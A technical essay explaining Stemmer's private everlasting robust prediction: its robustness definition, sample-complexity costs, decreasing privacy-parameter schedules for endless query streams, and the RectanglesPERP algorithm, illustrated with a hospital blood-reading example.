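$$x_i \begin{cases} \sim D & \text{with probability } \gamma,\\ = F(\text{all earlier inputs and outputs}) & \text{with probability } 1-\gamma. \end{cases}$$

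A predictor is an $(\alpha,\beta,\gamma,n)$-everlasting robust predictor for a concept class $C$ if, for every rule $c$ in $C$, every distribution $D$ and every adversary $F$,

$$\Pr[\,\exists r \geq 0 : \mathrm{error}_D(c,h_r) > \alpha\,] \leq \beta.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the accuracy condition of private everlasting prediction. A private everlasting robust predictor (PERP) must also be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private. Stemmer did not have to strengthen the privacy requirement, because the privacy game already lets an attacker choose the queries.

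The inequality measures error on $D$ alone, so the predictor may answer hostile queries arbitrarily. Requiring correct answers to those queries too would be impossible to satisfy for thresholds on the real line, since an adversary could keep querying points so close to the cut-off that no finite training set determines their labels. But the predictor must have an accurate hypothesis after every query, so it may not halt. The May 2023 version of GenericBBL therefore fails the definition, because it stops permanently after too many contested queries.

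A guarantee for one value of $\gamma$ also covers every larger value, but not necessarily smaller ones. The adversary can send ordinary readings from $D$, so a stream with 80 per cent legitimate queries is a special case of a stream with 50 per cent, in which three in five of the adversary's queries are ordinary readings. The hospital has to choose $\gamma$ before it knows how many records to collect, and the definition provides no way to check later whether it guessed too high.

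### Attacks that the definition leaves out

The coin flips make long runs of hostile queries practically impossible. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the chance that the next 100 queries are all hostile is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Even with $\gamma = 0.01$, the chance that the next 10,000 are all hostile is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$.

A real attacker does not send hostile queries at random times. Suppose a round of the predictor lasts 40,000 queries. A script that sends ten queries a second, at a time of night when no patients use the service, fills the whole round in 67 minutes. The next training set then contains no legitimate queries, and the predictor can go wrong permanently, as GenericBBL does when an attacker replaces a round. Even if this attacker accounts for far less than half of the traffic over a year, a guarantee for $\gamma = 0.5$ does not apply, because the hostile queries arrived together.

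The construction seems to need less than the definition assumes. It trains on a random sample of each round's queries, so it needs enough of them to be legitimate, but their order within the round does not matter. One could replace the coin flips with the condition that at least a share $\gamma$ of every round is legitimate, and bursts of attack queries much shorter than a round would then do no harm. The condition would also have to stop the attacker from choosing which legitimate queries enter a round. An attacker who could hold back patients with high readings until a round was over would bias the training set, even though every legitimate query in it came from a real patient. Stemmer's coin flips rule this out because they do not depend on the readings.

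The definition also assumes that the initial training records come from the right distribution and have correct labels. Naor and colleagues remark that their original construction extends, ignoring computing time, to training sets that no rule in the class fits perfectly. This extension covers noisy labels but not an attacker who tampers with chosen records, and Stemmer does not work out a robust version of it.

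Because $D$ never changes, honest newcomers can count as hostile. If the hospital opens a children's ward and children's readings follow a different pattern, their queries are not draws from $D$. The guarantee protects the answers for adults from being spoiled by these queries, but it does not cover the answers for children.

Limiting the average error rate also does not rule out attacks on chosen victims. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an attacker could cause the predictor to misdiagnose everyone in a band of readings that covers 5 per cent of patients, and the predictor would still satisfy the definition if it made few other mistakes. The targeted attacks on image networks in 2026 did this kind of damage.

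### Counting models, answers and new examples

To estimate the cost, Stemmer compares the number of queries a predictor can answer in a round with the number of examples it needs for the next. The calculation ignores constants and logarithms. A chunk of $\mathrm{VC}(C)/\alpha$ examples is enough to train a model with error $\alpha$, so $n$ examples give

$$m = \frac{\alpha n}{\mathrm{VC}(C)}$$

models. As in GenericBBL, the privacy budget covers about $\varepsilon^2m^2$ answers if any of them may be contested, and about $\varepsilon^2m^2/\alpha$ if all queries are legitimate.

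Without hostile queries, all the answered queries can go into the next training set, so there must be at least $n$ of them:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2m^2}{\alpha} = \frac{\varepsilon^2\alpha n^2}{\mathrm{VC}(C)^2} \geq n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\mathrm{VC}(C)^2}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With hostile queries, the predictor can count on only $\varepsilon^2m^2$ answers, and only a share $\gamma$ of the answered queries is useful for learning about $D$. The requirement becomes

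$$\gamma\,\varepsilon^2m^2 = \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2\alpha^2n^2}{\mathrm{VC}(C)^2} \geq n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\mathrm{VC}(C)^2}{\alpha^2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Stemmer calls the ratio of the two results, $1/(\alpha\gamma)$, the "price of robustness". For a class of VC dimension 10, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, each chunk has 100 examples and the figures are:

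| Predictor | Labelled examples | Models | Queries answered in the first round | Legitimate ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Robust, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 20,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Robust, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Robust, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The robust formula gives 10,000 examples even when $\gamma$ is almost 1, ten times as many as the non-robust predictor needs. A hospital that expects very few hostile queries could avoid most of this jump. If a share $1-\gamma$ is hostile, at most about $\alpha + 1 - \gamma$ of all queries are contested, and the same rough arithmetic gives

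$$n \approx \frac{(\alpha+1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{VC}(C)^2}{\alpha^2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If 1 per cent of queries are hostile, that is about 1,100 examples instead of 10,000. But an attacker who sends more contested queries than the hospital expected can again exhaust the budget.

### Training on a mixture without being misled by it

The calculation treats hostile queries as useless, but they can also do harm by diluting the training set, as they do with GenericBBL.

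The remedy is to make the chunks larger. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the predictor in the table can keep all 40,000 queries of the first round and split them into 200 chunks of 200, each with about 100 legitimate queries. A model that fits all the examples in its chunk also fits those 100. By the standard VC bound, with high probability, *every* rule in the class that fits a large enough sample from $D$ has a small error on $D$. Hostile examples can influence which of these rules a model picks, but all of them have a small error. Dilution worked against GenericBBL because its chunks stayed the same size while the number of legitimate examples in each fell.

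LabelBoost, the procedure that chooses labels for the next training set, needs a similar correction. All the mistakes of the rule it picks may fall on the legitimate examples, so its error target has to be $\gamma\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. This change has little effect, because the accuracy lemma depends mainly on the product of the error target and the set's size. The target is multiplied by $\gamma$ and the size by $1/\gamma$, so the product stays the same.

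Stemmer does not write out these steps. He says the result follows from essentially the same analysis as the original theorem and explains only where the extra factor of $1/(\alpha\gamma)$ comes from. Based on the steps above, his claim seems right, but the published argument is a sketch without constants or a full algorithm.

### Why the legitimate share may fall over time

Stemmer remarks that $\gamma$ could decrease as the predictor runs, which would let the predictor withstand a growing proportion of hostile queries. He keeps $\gamma$ fixed only for simplicity.

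This is because the number of queries the predictor can answer grows with the square of the number of models. Suppose that the error target halves in each round, as in GenericBBL, and that the number of legitimate examples in the training set grows eightfold. The number of models, $\alpha n/\mathrm{VC}(C)$, then grows fourfold, and the number of queries the predictor can answer grows sixteenfold. The predictor needs only eight times as many legitimate queries as in the previous round, so their share can halve. A predictor that starts with $\gamma = 0.5$ could, after ten such rounds, learn from a stream in which about one query in 2,000 is legitimate.

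This makes each round sixteen times as long as the last without reducing the number of legitimate queries the predictor needs, which keeps growing. An attacker with a fixed capacity would therefore do best to attack early, when a short burst can still fill a whole round and the predictor tolerates the smallest proportion of hostile queries.

### Settling the dependence on the error rate

The factor of $1/\alpha$ that robustness adds to the training set size depends on which version of the non-robust predictor is the baseline. Stemmer says the training set of Naor and colleagues grows as $1/\alpha$, but it grows as $1/\alpha^3$ in the May 2023 version of their paper and as $1/\alpha^2$ in the conference version.

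All three can be right, because they describe different ways of taking the vote. Keep $\varepsilon$ fixed, and let a round answer about as many queries as there are training examples, which is $m\,\mathrm{VC}(C)/\alpha$. If $k$ of these answers use up budget, composition requires noise of about $\sqrt{k}/m$ in the share of votes. The number of models must be large enough to keep that noise within the margin that the vote allows:

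| Way of voting | Answers that use budget ($k$) | Noise allowed | Models needed | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every vote (conference version) | $m\,\mathrm{VC}/\alpha$ | a constant | $\mathrm{VC}/\alpha$ | $\mathrm{VC}^2/\alpha^2$ |
| BetweenThresholds, thresholds within $\alpha$ of one half (May 2023) | $m\,\mathrm{VC}$ | about $\alpha$ | $\mathrm{VC}/\alpha^2$ | $\mathrm{VC}^2/\alpha^3$ |
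| BetweenThresholds, thresholds a constant distance from one half | $m\,\mathrm{VC}$ | a constant | $\mathrm{VC}$ | $\mathrm{VC}^2/\alpha$ |

The May 2023 version saved budget on clear answers but lost more than it saved, because the narrow band between its thresholds left little room for noise. A wide band, such as the one between 3/8 and 5/8 in Yan's later predictor, avoids this.

Naor and colleagues only sketch the version in which the number of examples grows with $1/\alpha$. The conference version, which they prove in full, already accounts for every answer, as a robust predictor must. Making that version robust multiplies the number of examples it needs by only $1/\gamma$. In the example above, the conference version needs 10,000 examples, and making it robust at $\gamma = 0.5$ doubles that to 20,000.

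None of these figures is a practical estimate, because the omitted constants and logarithms are still enormous in the conference version. Even without robustness, that version's formula requires more than $10^{17}$ labelled examples for VC dimension 10, a final error of 10 per cent, a 5 per cent risk of failure, $\varepsilon$ just below 1 and $\delta$ of one in a million.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

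Stemmer proves an upper bound, so this many examples are enough for a robust predictor but may not be necessary. Neither he, nor Naor and colleagues, nor Yan gives a lower bound for PERP.

A robust predictor's first answer is a private prediction, and Dwork and Feldman showed earlier that privately answering a single query needs at least about $\mathrm{VC}(C)/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ examples in the worst case. The distribution may include about $\mathrm{VC}(C)$ rare inputs, each with probability around $\alpha/\mathrm{VC}(C)$, so only about $\alpha n/\mathrm{VC}(C)$ of the $n$ records show the correct label of any one of them. If $\varepsilon$ times that number is well below 1 (and $\delta$ is small), privacy requires nearly the same answer whichever label those records have. In the example, the lower bound is 100 examples, while the upper bounds are 20,000 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 1,000,000 for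 $\gamma = 0.01$.

It may be possible to close much of that gap. Naor and colleagues leave open whether the number of examples could grow linearly with the VC dimension instead of with its square. Stemmer leaves open whether the number of examples a general robust predictor needs could grow only with $1/\alpha$, or more slowly than $1/\gamma$. He achieves both for two classes, axis-parallel rectangles and decision stumps.

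For finite concept classes, the sample complexity does not have to depend on $\gamma$. The hospital can train a private learner on its records and never update it, so hostile queries have no effect. Naor and colleagues cite Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues' result that any finite class has a private learner with sample complexity of order $\log|C|$. With the other parameters included, this is about $\log|C|/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ when the labels are correct.

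That can be much cheaper than learning from queries. Boxes in five dimensions have VC dimension 10. If each coordinate is a 64-bit number, the natural logarithm of the number of boxes is about 440, so a private learner needs about 4,400 examples before constants, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ as before. The general robust predictor needs 20,000 for $\gamma = 0.5$. On these estimates, it needs fewer examples than the private learner only if

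$$\log|C| > \frac{\mathrm{VC}(C)^2}{\alpha\,\gamma\,\varepsilon},$$

which is 2,000 in this case, and 100,000 for $\gamma = 0.01$. Its main use is therefore for classes that are extremely large for their VC dimension, and for infinite domains where private learning is impossible.

For thresholds on the real line, which no private learner can learn, the number of examples must grow at least slightly as $\gamma$ shrinks. The proof adapts a reduction by Naor and colleagues, which turns a predictor's answers into a private learner by sending the predictor roughly $|X|\log|X|$ random queries from a finite domain $X$. If $\gamma$ is far smaller than $1/(|X|\log|X|)$, a stream of that length will probably contain no legitimate query, so a robust predictor must stay accurate even if all the queries are random points. The reduction then works with a slightly larger error, and the predictor needs on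 the order of $\log^*|X|$ examples, as any private learner does. The largest domain this argument allows gives a lower bound of about $\log^*(1/\gamma)$. For a $\gamma$ of one in a million, $\log^*(1/\gamma)$ is 5, while the factor $1/\gamma$ in the upper bound is a million.

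## Can privacy hold over an endless stream of queries?

The sample sizes so far all assume fixed privacy parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. An everlasting predictor can keep $\varepsilon$ fixed because it discards each query after using it for a round or two, so the privacy loss from one query does not build up. But however small a fixed $\delta$ is, once the stream is long enough, the predictor can reveal many people's queries in full and still satisfy the guarantee.

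### How rare failures add up

Stemmer illustrates this with an algorithm that publishes each record it receives with probability $\delta$ and reveals nothing else. Changing one record affects the output only if the algorithm publishes that record, so the algorithm is $(0,\delta)$-differentially private. If $\delta$ is one in a million and there are a billion records, it publishes about a thousand of them. Even with only $1/\delta$ records, it has about a 63 per cent chance of publishing at least one.

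A predictor that outputs only labels could still reveal queries by encoding them in those labels. Suppose the hospital's predictor stores each query with probability $\delta$. Whenever someone asks about a reading of exactly zero, which no patient has, it answers with one binary digit of the last query it stored, moving to the next digit each round. Anyone who sends 64 zeros in a row can then read a patient's blood level. The predictor is still accurate for patients, and the flaw adds only $\delta$ to its privacy parameters. Stemmer does not claim that GenericBBL behaves like this, but the definition would allow it.

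*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016), a study of markets in which people bet on future events, uses a definition of privacy for unbounded streams that lets $\varepsilon$ grow over time but holds $\delta$ constant. It notes that a growing $\delta$ would probably be unacceptable where privacy matters, and that larger databases usually call for a smaller $\delta$.

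A predictor that protects only its training set can use a fixed $\delta$, because the number of training records never changes. Private everlasting prediction also protects the queries, so Stemmer requires $1/\delta$ to be much larger than their total number, $T$. All the constructions he knew of, except those for classes that are easy to learn privately, need a training set that grows with a power of $\log(1/\delta)$, and therefore with a power of $\log T$. If that power is $k$, squaring the number of queries multiplies the training set by about $2^k$.

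This growth is slow, but it means the hospital must decide, before collecting its records, how many queries to allow for. GenericBBL can keep answering accurately beyond that number, but its privacy guarantee gradually becomes meaningless.

### A smaller allowance for each new query

Stemmer's remedy is to give the $i$-th record its own parameter, $\delta(i)$, and to keep the sum of all these parameters below a fixed total, $\delta^*$. For an algorithm $M$ that receives its whole dataset at once, the new definition is simple. If $S$ and $S'$ differ only in the $i$-th record, then for every set $E$ of outcomes,

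$$\Pr[M(S)\in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(S')\in E]+\delta(i).$$

An algorithm that publishes record $i$ with probability $\delta(i)$ satisfies this condition, but it publishes at most $\delta^*$ records in expectation, however many it receives.

The sum stays bounded if $\delta(i)$ falls quickly enough. In the following schedule, each phase has twice as many queries as the one before, and the allowance for each query is an eighth of what it was:

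| Phase | Queries in the phase | $\delta$ for each query | Sum over the phase | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | $7.5\times10^{-8}$ | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 2 million | $9.4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.01875 | 0.09375 |
| 3 | 4 million | $1.2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00469 | 0.09844 |
| 4 | 8 million | $1.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.00117 | 0.09961 |
| 10 | 512 million | $5.6\times10^{-16}$ | 0.0000003 | 0.0999999 |

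Each phase adds a quarter of what the previous phase added, so the running total approaches 0.1 but never reaches it. By the end of phase ten, the predictor has answered just over a billion queries. An algorithm that used its full allowance under this schedule would have published 0.1 queries on average, compared with about a thousand if $\delta$ had stayed at one in a million. A hospital would want a much smaller total, which it can get by dividing every $\delta$ in the table by the same number.

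A decline as slow as $\delta(i) = c/i$, for some constant $c$, would not work, because the sum would reach about $21c$ after a billion queries and keep growing without limit. With $c/i^2$, the sum would never exceed $1.65c$.

The schedule also requires fewer records from the hospital than a constant $\delta$ would. To keep the expected number of published queries at 0.1 with a constant $\delta$, the hospital would have to set $\delta$ to $10^{-10}$ for a billion queries and $10^{-19}$ for a billion billion. The size of the training set depends on the natural logarithm of $1/\delta$, which would be 23 for a billion queries and 44 for a billion billion. Under the schedule, the hospital's own records only have to support the first phase, where the logarithm is about 16. Later phases need larger training sets because their $\delta$ is smaller, but those consist of queries, so the hospital doesn't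 have to collect more records.

Stemmer's algorithm for rectangles follows this pattern, dividing $\delta$ by eight from one phase to the next while the phases slightly more than double in size. The initial training set depends on $\delta^*$ but not on $T$, which is why he calls the predictor "truly everlasting". He proves this for rectangles and decision stumps, but his result for general concept classes still uses a single $\delta$. Stemmer does not adapt GenericBBL in the same way, but this looks possible because its training sets grow more than eightfold per round, while $\log(1/\delta)$ would need to grow only by a constant amount.

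### When the attacker chooses the moment

In the privacy game, the attacker can observe the predictor's behavior before choosing the challenge round $r^*$. Both $r^*$ and the parameter $\delta(r^*)$ that should apply are therefore random.

One solution is to consider each possible challenge round separately. Let $V_0$ be what the attacker sees if the predictor receives no query in the challenge round, and $V_1$ what it sees if the predictor receives the query. Stemmer's Definition 3.8 (numbered 3.7 in the conference version) requires, for every attacker, every round $i$ and every event $E$,

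$$\Pr[V_0\in E \mid r^*=i] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[V_1\in E \mid r^*=i]+\delta(i),$$

and the same with $V_0$ and $V_1$ swapped. If $\delta(i)$ is the same for every round, this implies the original definition with that $\delta$.

But this version is too strict. Suppose that, with probability one in a million, a predictor announces at the start that it will publish the first query, and that otherwise it publishes nothing. This predictor satisfies the original definition with $\delta$ equal to one in a million. Under Definition 3.8, an attacker can choose to make its challenge in round one only if it has seen the announcement. The predictor then publishes the query in every run with a challenge in round one, so the condition fails for any $\delta(1)$ below 1, however rare those runs are.

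Stemmer's relaxed version, Definition 3.9, takes this into account by replacing the conditional probability with a joint one:

$$\Pr[V_0\in E \text{ and } r^*=i] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[V_1\in E \text{ and } r^*=i]+\delta(i),$$

again in both directions. The announcing predictor now passes with $\delta(1)$ at one in a million, because that is the probability that it makes the announcement at all.

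Any predictor that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the relaxed one. Multiplying the strict inequality by the probability that $r^*=i$ gives the relaxed inequality, because the last term becomes $\delta(i)\cdot\Pr[r^*=i]$, which is at most $\delta(i)$. This probability is the same in both runs because they do not differ before the challenge. The two versions differ only for attackers who let the predictor's behaviour or their own coin flips determine the challenge round. If the attacker fixes the round in advance, $r^*=i$ is certain and the inequalities are identical.

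### Why a small total prevents leakage

Stemmer defines a leakage attack to check that the relaxed definition still rules out what the publishing algorithm does. An attacker interacts with a predictor for $T$ rounds. In some rounds, which the attacker may choose as it goes along, the predictor receives a random number between 0 and 1 that is hidden from the attacker. The attacker chooses all the other inputs and sees every answer. The predictor is leaking if some attacker can name one of the hidden numbers exactly at the end, with probability at least 1/2.

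Stemmer proves that a predictor is not leaking if it satisfies Definition 3.9 and its $\delta(i)$ add up to less than 1/8. The proof, by contradiction, turns a successful leakage attack into a winning strategy for the privacy game:

1. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability at least 1/2. For some round $i$, the probability that the round contains a hidden number and the attacker names that number must be more than $4\delta(i)$. Otherwise the total over all rounds would be less than $4\times\frac18=\frac12$.
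2. A second attacker now plays the privacy game and runs the first one as a subroutine. It draws the hidden numbers itself and passes them to the predictor. If round $i$ calls for a hidden number, it makes that number its challenge.
3. The privacy game conceals the answer to the challenge, but the first attacker expects to see one. The second attacker flips a coin and passes on the result, which is correct half the time.
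4. If the predictor received the number and the coin was correct, the first attacker is in exactly the situation it was designed for. It therefore names the number in round $i$ with probability more than $2\delta(i)$.
5. If the predictor received no query in that round, its answers contain no information about the number, and the chance of naming it is zero.

Definition 3.9 allows the probability in step 4 to be at most $e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta(i)$, so there is a contradiction.

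The argument proves a stronger bound than the stated result. The coin flip adds a factor of two, so the chance of naming the hidden number of round $i$ is at most $2\delta(i)$, and the chance of naming any hidden number is at most $2\delta^*$. If $\delta^*$ is one in a million, an attacker's chance of success is at most two in a million, however long the stream runs. The limit of 1/8 only ensures that the predictor is not leaking in Stemmer's sense, and a hospital should aim far lower.

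Even then, a predictor can pass this test without being private in any useful sense. The hidden numbers have endlessly many decimals, so the probability of guessing one exactly by luck is zero. Multiplying that probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ still gives zero, so the test puts no limit on $\varepsilon$. A predictor with $\varepsilon=50$ could pass it while revealing with near certainty whether a patient's reading was high or low. Only a small $\varepsilon$ protects against such partial inferences.

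### What the relaxed definition gives up

With a constant $\delta$, Definition 3.9 guarantees less than the original definition. Suppose a predictor will receive 1,000 queries. At the start, it picks one round at random, announces its choice, and publishes the query that arrives in that round. Each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked, so the predictor satisfies Definition 3.9 with $\delta = 0.001$. But an attacker who waits for the announced round wins the privacy game every time, so the predictor fails the original definition for any $\delta$ below 1.

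Bounding the sum removes this weakness. Adding up the inequality over all rounds shows that any predictor satisfying Definition 3.9 also satisfies the original definition with $\delta = \delta^*$, at least for the queries. In the example of the 1,000 queries, the sum is 1, so the guarantee provides no protection. When $\delta^*$ is small, the relaxed definition protects more than the original with the same $\delta^*$, because it also limits the risk in each round.

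Definition 3.9 as written covers only the queries, because it starts with round one and the training set belongs to round zero. This looks like an oversight, since Stemmer's privacy proof for rectangles also covers the training set, using the $\delta$ of the first phase. The same $\delta$ applies to all $n$ training records, so it should be well below $1/n$.

The schedule also protects patients unequally. In the table, the first million queries use three quarters of the total allowance, though they make up only about a thousandth of the first billion. The $\delta$ for a query in phase one is about 134 million times the $\delta$ for a query in phase ten. Even so, every patient has a smaller $\delta$ than under a constant $\delta$ of one in a million. An attacker cannot exploit the schedule to weaken anyone's protection by flooding the predictor with queries, because $\delta(i)$ depends only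 on a query's position in the stream, and extra queries only push later patients towards smaller values.

All these definitions protect single queries, so by group privacy someone who sends many queries gets less protection. Whatever the schedule for $\delta$, the total $\varepsilon$ grows with each query, and it has no limit for a patient who keeps sending queries for life. *Temporally Discounted Differential Privacy for Evolving Datasets on an Infinite Horizon* (2019) examined the related problem of a system that keeps publishing noisy reports on a changing dataset. It found that pure differential privacy might require ever more noise, and proposed giving less weight to older privacy losses because old information may no longer matter. Stemmer's definition does not discount $\varepsilon$ over time.

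### Later work

No published work seems to have adopted or criticised Stemmer's relaxation. Yan uses a single $\delta$, which is reasonable because Yan's predictor protects only the training set. Yan's comparison of earlier results lists Naor and colleagues' sample complexity as independent of $T$. This is correct for a fixed $\delta$, but not if $\delta$ must stay below $1/T$.

The same issue affects a result in *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, October 2026), which studies predictors that are shown the correct label after each answer. For every class of finite Littlestone dimension, the paper constructs a private predictor whose expected number of mistakes does not depend on $T$ and grows with $\log^2(1/\delta)$. But if $\delta$ has to be below $1/T$, the bound grows with at least $\log^2 T$.

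Sanyal uses this bound to show that private prediction can make far fewer mistakes than private online learning, which releases a full hypothesis in every round. The comparison sets $\delta$ at about $1/\log T$, which is roughly 0.05 for a billion rounds. An algorithm that published each record with this probability would expose about 48 million people. When $\delta$ is below $1/T$, the known bounds no longer show an advantage for prediction, because the lower bound for learning is only of order $\log T$.

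Some algorithms exploit a large $\delta$. Sanyal cites a "name-and-shame" learner that makes about $1/\delta$ mistakes, however long the stream is. It learns from a small random sample of the examples, and it satisfies the privacy definition without relying on noise because any given example is unlikely to be sampled.

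## How do rectangles and decision stumps avoid most of the cost?

The general robust predictor needs many labelled examples because it votes among many complete models and each contested query uses up privacy budget without supplying anything the predictor can use. Stemmer's predictor for axis-parallel rectangles avoids both problems. It keeps a single rectangle, stored as sets of data points along the sides. A contested query always falls among the points of one of these sets, so the predictor can save such queries and use them to replace the set's points when the privacy budget for those points runs out.

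### An interval on a line

In one dimension, a rectangle is an interval. Suppose that a blood reading is normal exactly when it lies between 40 and 80, that the hospital doesn't know these limits, and that the label 1 now means "normal". From the normal readings in its records, the hospital keeps only the ten lowest and the ten highest as two boundary sets. The left set is

40.2, 40.7, 41.1, 41.6, 42.0, 42.5, 42.9, 43.4, 43.8, 44.3

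and the right set lies between 75.9 and 79.6.

When a query arrives, the predictor counts the points of the left set that lie above it. If most of them do, the reading is probably too low to be normal, and the answer is 0. If hardly any do, the reading passes, and the predictor counts the points of the right set that lie below it. Only a reading that passes both tests gets the label 1. The predictor makes these comparisons with BetweenThresholds, the noisy mechanism that GenericBBL used for its votes, and a contested result is here called "medium". With thresholds of 2.5 and 5, and ignoring the noise, four queries would go like this:

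| Query | Sent by | Left points above it | Right points below it | Answer | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | a patient | 0 (low) | 0 (low) | 1 | none |
| 12.0 | an attacker | 10 (high) | not tested | 0 | none |
| 42.7 | a patient | 4 (medium) | not tested | 0 (wrong) | yes |
| 43.1 | an attacker | 3 (medium) | not tested | 0 (wrong) | yes |

Only the two readings deep inside the left set use up budget. Both lie between 40.2 and 44.3, so they could serve as boundary points themselves, and the predictor saves them in a replacement set. After about 20 medium answers, it discards the left set and continues with the replacement set and a fresh budget.

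The patient with a reading of 42.7 gets a wrong answer, as does anyone else with a reading between 40 and 43.4. Such patients are rare if the hospital has enough records, because the range of the ten lowest normal readings then contains only a small share of all patients.

An attacker could exhaust GenericBBL by repeating one borderline reading. If they send 43.1 twenty times to this predictor, they merely give it a left set that consists of twenty copies of 43.1. It then treats readings from 43.1 upwards as normal, which is slightly closer to the true limit than 43.4. No other reading can now split the left set, because either all its points lie above the reading or none do. The attacker therefore can't get another medium answer on that side. (If the predictor breaks ties at random, they can, but each one again supplies a replacement point.)

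Noise makes this harder. In an endless stream, the noise will occasionally be so large that a reading of 12.0 comes out as medium and enters the replacement set. The boundary sets must therefore be large compared with the noise and grow over time, because a longer stream produces more extreme noise values.

### RectanglesPERP

The full algorithm, RectanglesPERP, handles $d$ dimensions. A hospital could use it for $d$ different blood readings, where a patient gets the label 1 only if all of them are in the normal range. There are $2d$ boundary sets, called $\mathrm{Left}_j$ and $\mathrm{Right}_j$ for each axis $j$. The algorithm runs in phases, and phase $p$ works as follows:

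1. Take positive examples from the hospital's records or, after the first phase, from the queries that the predictor labelled 1 in the previous phase. Put about $m_p$ of those with the smallest $j$-th coordinate into $\mathrm{Left}_j$ and about $m_p$ of those with the largest into $\mathrm{Right}_j$. No example goes into two sets.
2. Before each query, check whether any boundary set has used up its allowance of about $2m_p$ medium answers. If so, exchange it for its replacement set.
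3. When a query arrives, run the Left and Right tests on each axis in turn. If a test returns "high", answer 0 and stop. If it returns "medium", answer 0, save the query in the replacement set for that side, and stop.
4. If all $2d$ tests return "low", answer 1. Save the query with its answer in a dataset $D$, as for the "high" queries in step 3.
5. After $t_p$ queries, start the next phase with the positive examples in $D$. The error target $\alpha_p$ halves, $\delta_p$ falls to about an eighth, and $m_p$ grows slowly.

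A query can produce at most one medium answer, and the predictor saves it in either one replacement set or $D$, but not both. Each query therefore has few ways to influence later answers.

The algorithm is also fast. It answers a query using at most $2d$ counts, whereas GenericBBL has to list every way a rule in the concept class could label a set of points.

### Choosing the boundary sets

Step 1 puts each patient's record in at most one boundary set, but removing one record can still change all $2d$ sets, because the membership of later sets depends on the earlier ones. Suppose the hospital removes the record of a patient in $\mathrm{Left}_1$. Another patient takes the free place and may then be missing from $\mathrm{Left}_2$, where a third patient fills the gap, and so on. The privacy losses of the sets could therefore add up.

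Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Privately Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles*, had faced the same problem in a private learner for rectangles. If every set may change, composition leaves each set only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2d}$ of the privacy budget, and the number of examples grows with $d^{1.5}$ instead of $d$. A natural remedy is to choose the size of each set at random. If $\mathrm{Left}_1$ is one point smaller without the patient's record than with it, the same patients remain for the later sets in both cases, so those sets need not change. Sadigurschi and Stemmer could not prove that this was enough. Their argument needed to pair each sequence of random sizes in one case with a different sequence in the other, but several sequences could be paired with the same one. They reached linear growth in $d$ with a more complicated algorithm.

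Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*, then proved that the simple remedy works. Their method, Reorder-Slice-Compute (RSC), repeatedly sorts the remaining data in any chosen order, cuts off a slice of random size, and runs a private computation on it. The size is $m$ plus a geometric random number, for which each value is less likely than the one before by a factor of $e^{-\varepsilon}$. If each computation is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private, then $\tau$ slices together are private with parameters

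$$O\!\left(\varepsilon\log(1/\hat\delta)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\delta + 2\tau\delta,$$

for any $\hat\delta > 0$ that one cares to choose. The first parameter does not depend on the number of slices.

The proof compares two runs whose data differ in one record. There is no privacy loss as long as both runs cut off the same slice. Each time the slices differ, the random sizes make the runs match again with probability at least 1/6. So on average at most six slices cause a privacy loss, and the chance that more than 76 do is below one in a million.

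### Hiding when a budget runs out

As with GenericBBL, stopping exactly after the last permitted medium answer would reveal that the last query was contested. Stemmer prevents this with a private counter called Stopper. Before each query, it adds fresh Laplace noise to the number of medium answers so far and stops the set if the result reaches the allowance $k$. He combines it with a version of BetweenThresholds that never stops on its own, and calls the combination ChallengeBT. Because of the noise, Stopper may let the count go somewhat above $k$. ChallengeBT therefore sets aside privacy budget for

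$$k' = k + \frac{8}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\,\log\frac{T}{\delta}$$

medium answers over at most $T$ queries. The chance that it needs more is at most $\delta/2$, which the privacy guarantee can absorb. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2023), in *On Differentially Private Online Predictions*, had earlier built a similar mechanism, ChallengeAT, for predictors that see the correct label after each answer.

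### Why hostile queries cannot move the boundary far

Stemmer's accuracy proof starts from a limit $\Delta_p$ that the noise in phase $p$ exceeds only with a small probability. The two thresholds are $\Delta_p$ and $2\Delta_p$, and each boundary set has at least $4\Delta_p$ points. (The example with ten points fits this pattern, with $\Delta = 2.5$.) As long as the noise stays within the limit, the tests have the following properties:

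- A query with a medium result lies within the range of the boundary set. Its noisy count is between $\Delta_p$ and $2\Delta_p$, so its true count is above zero and below $3\Delta_p$, and the set has points on both sides of it.
- A query with the label 1 really is positive. Its true count in every test is below $2\Delta_p$, so on every side at least half of the boundary points lie no further in than the query does, and those points lie within the true limits.
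- A query that lies further in than all the boundary points gets the label 1, because its true count is zero in every test.

By the first property, replacing a set during a phase never extends its range, no matter who sent the new points. In several dimensions, a hostile query that enters $\mathrm{Left}_1$ may lie far outside the rectangle on another axis. This is harmless because only the query's first coordinate matters for $\mathrm{Left}_1$.

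Because of the other two properties, the predictor may call a normal patient abnormal, but it never calls an abnormal patient normal. The positive labels in $D$ are therefore all correct, and the predictor, unlike GenericBBL, can use its own answers as training data.

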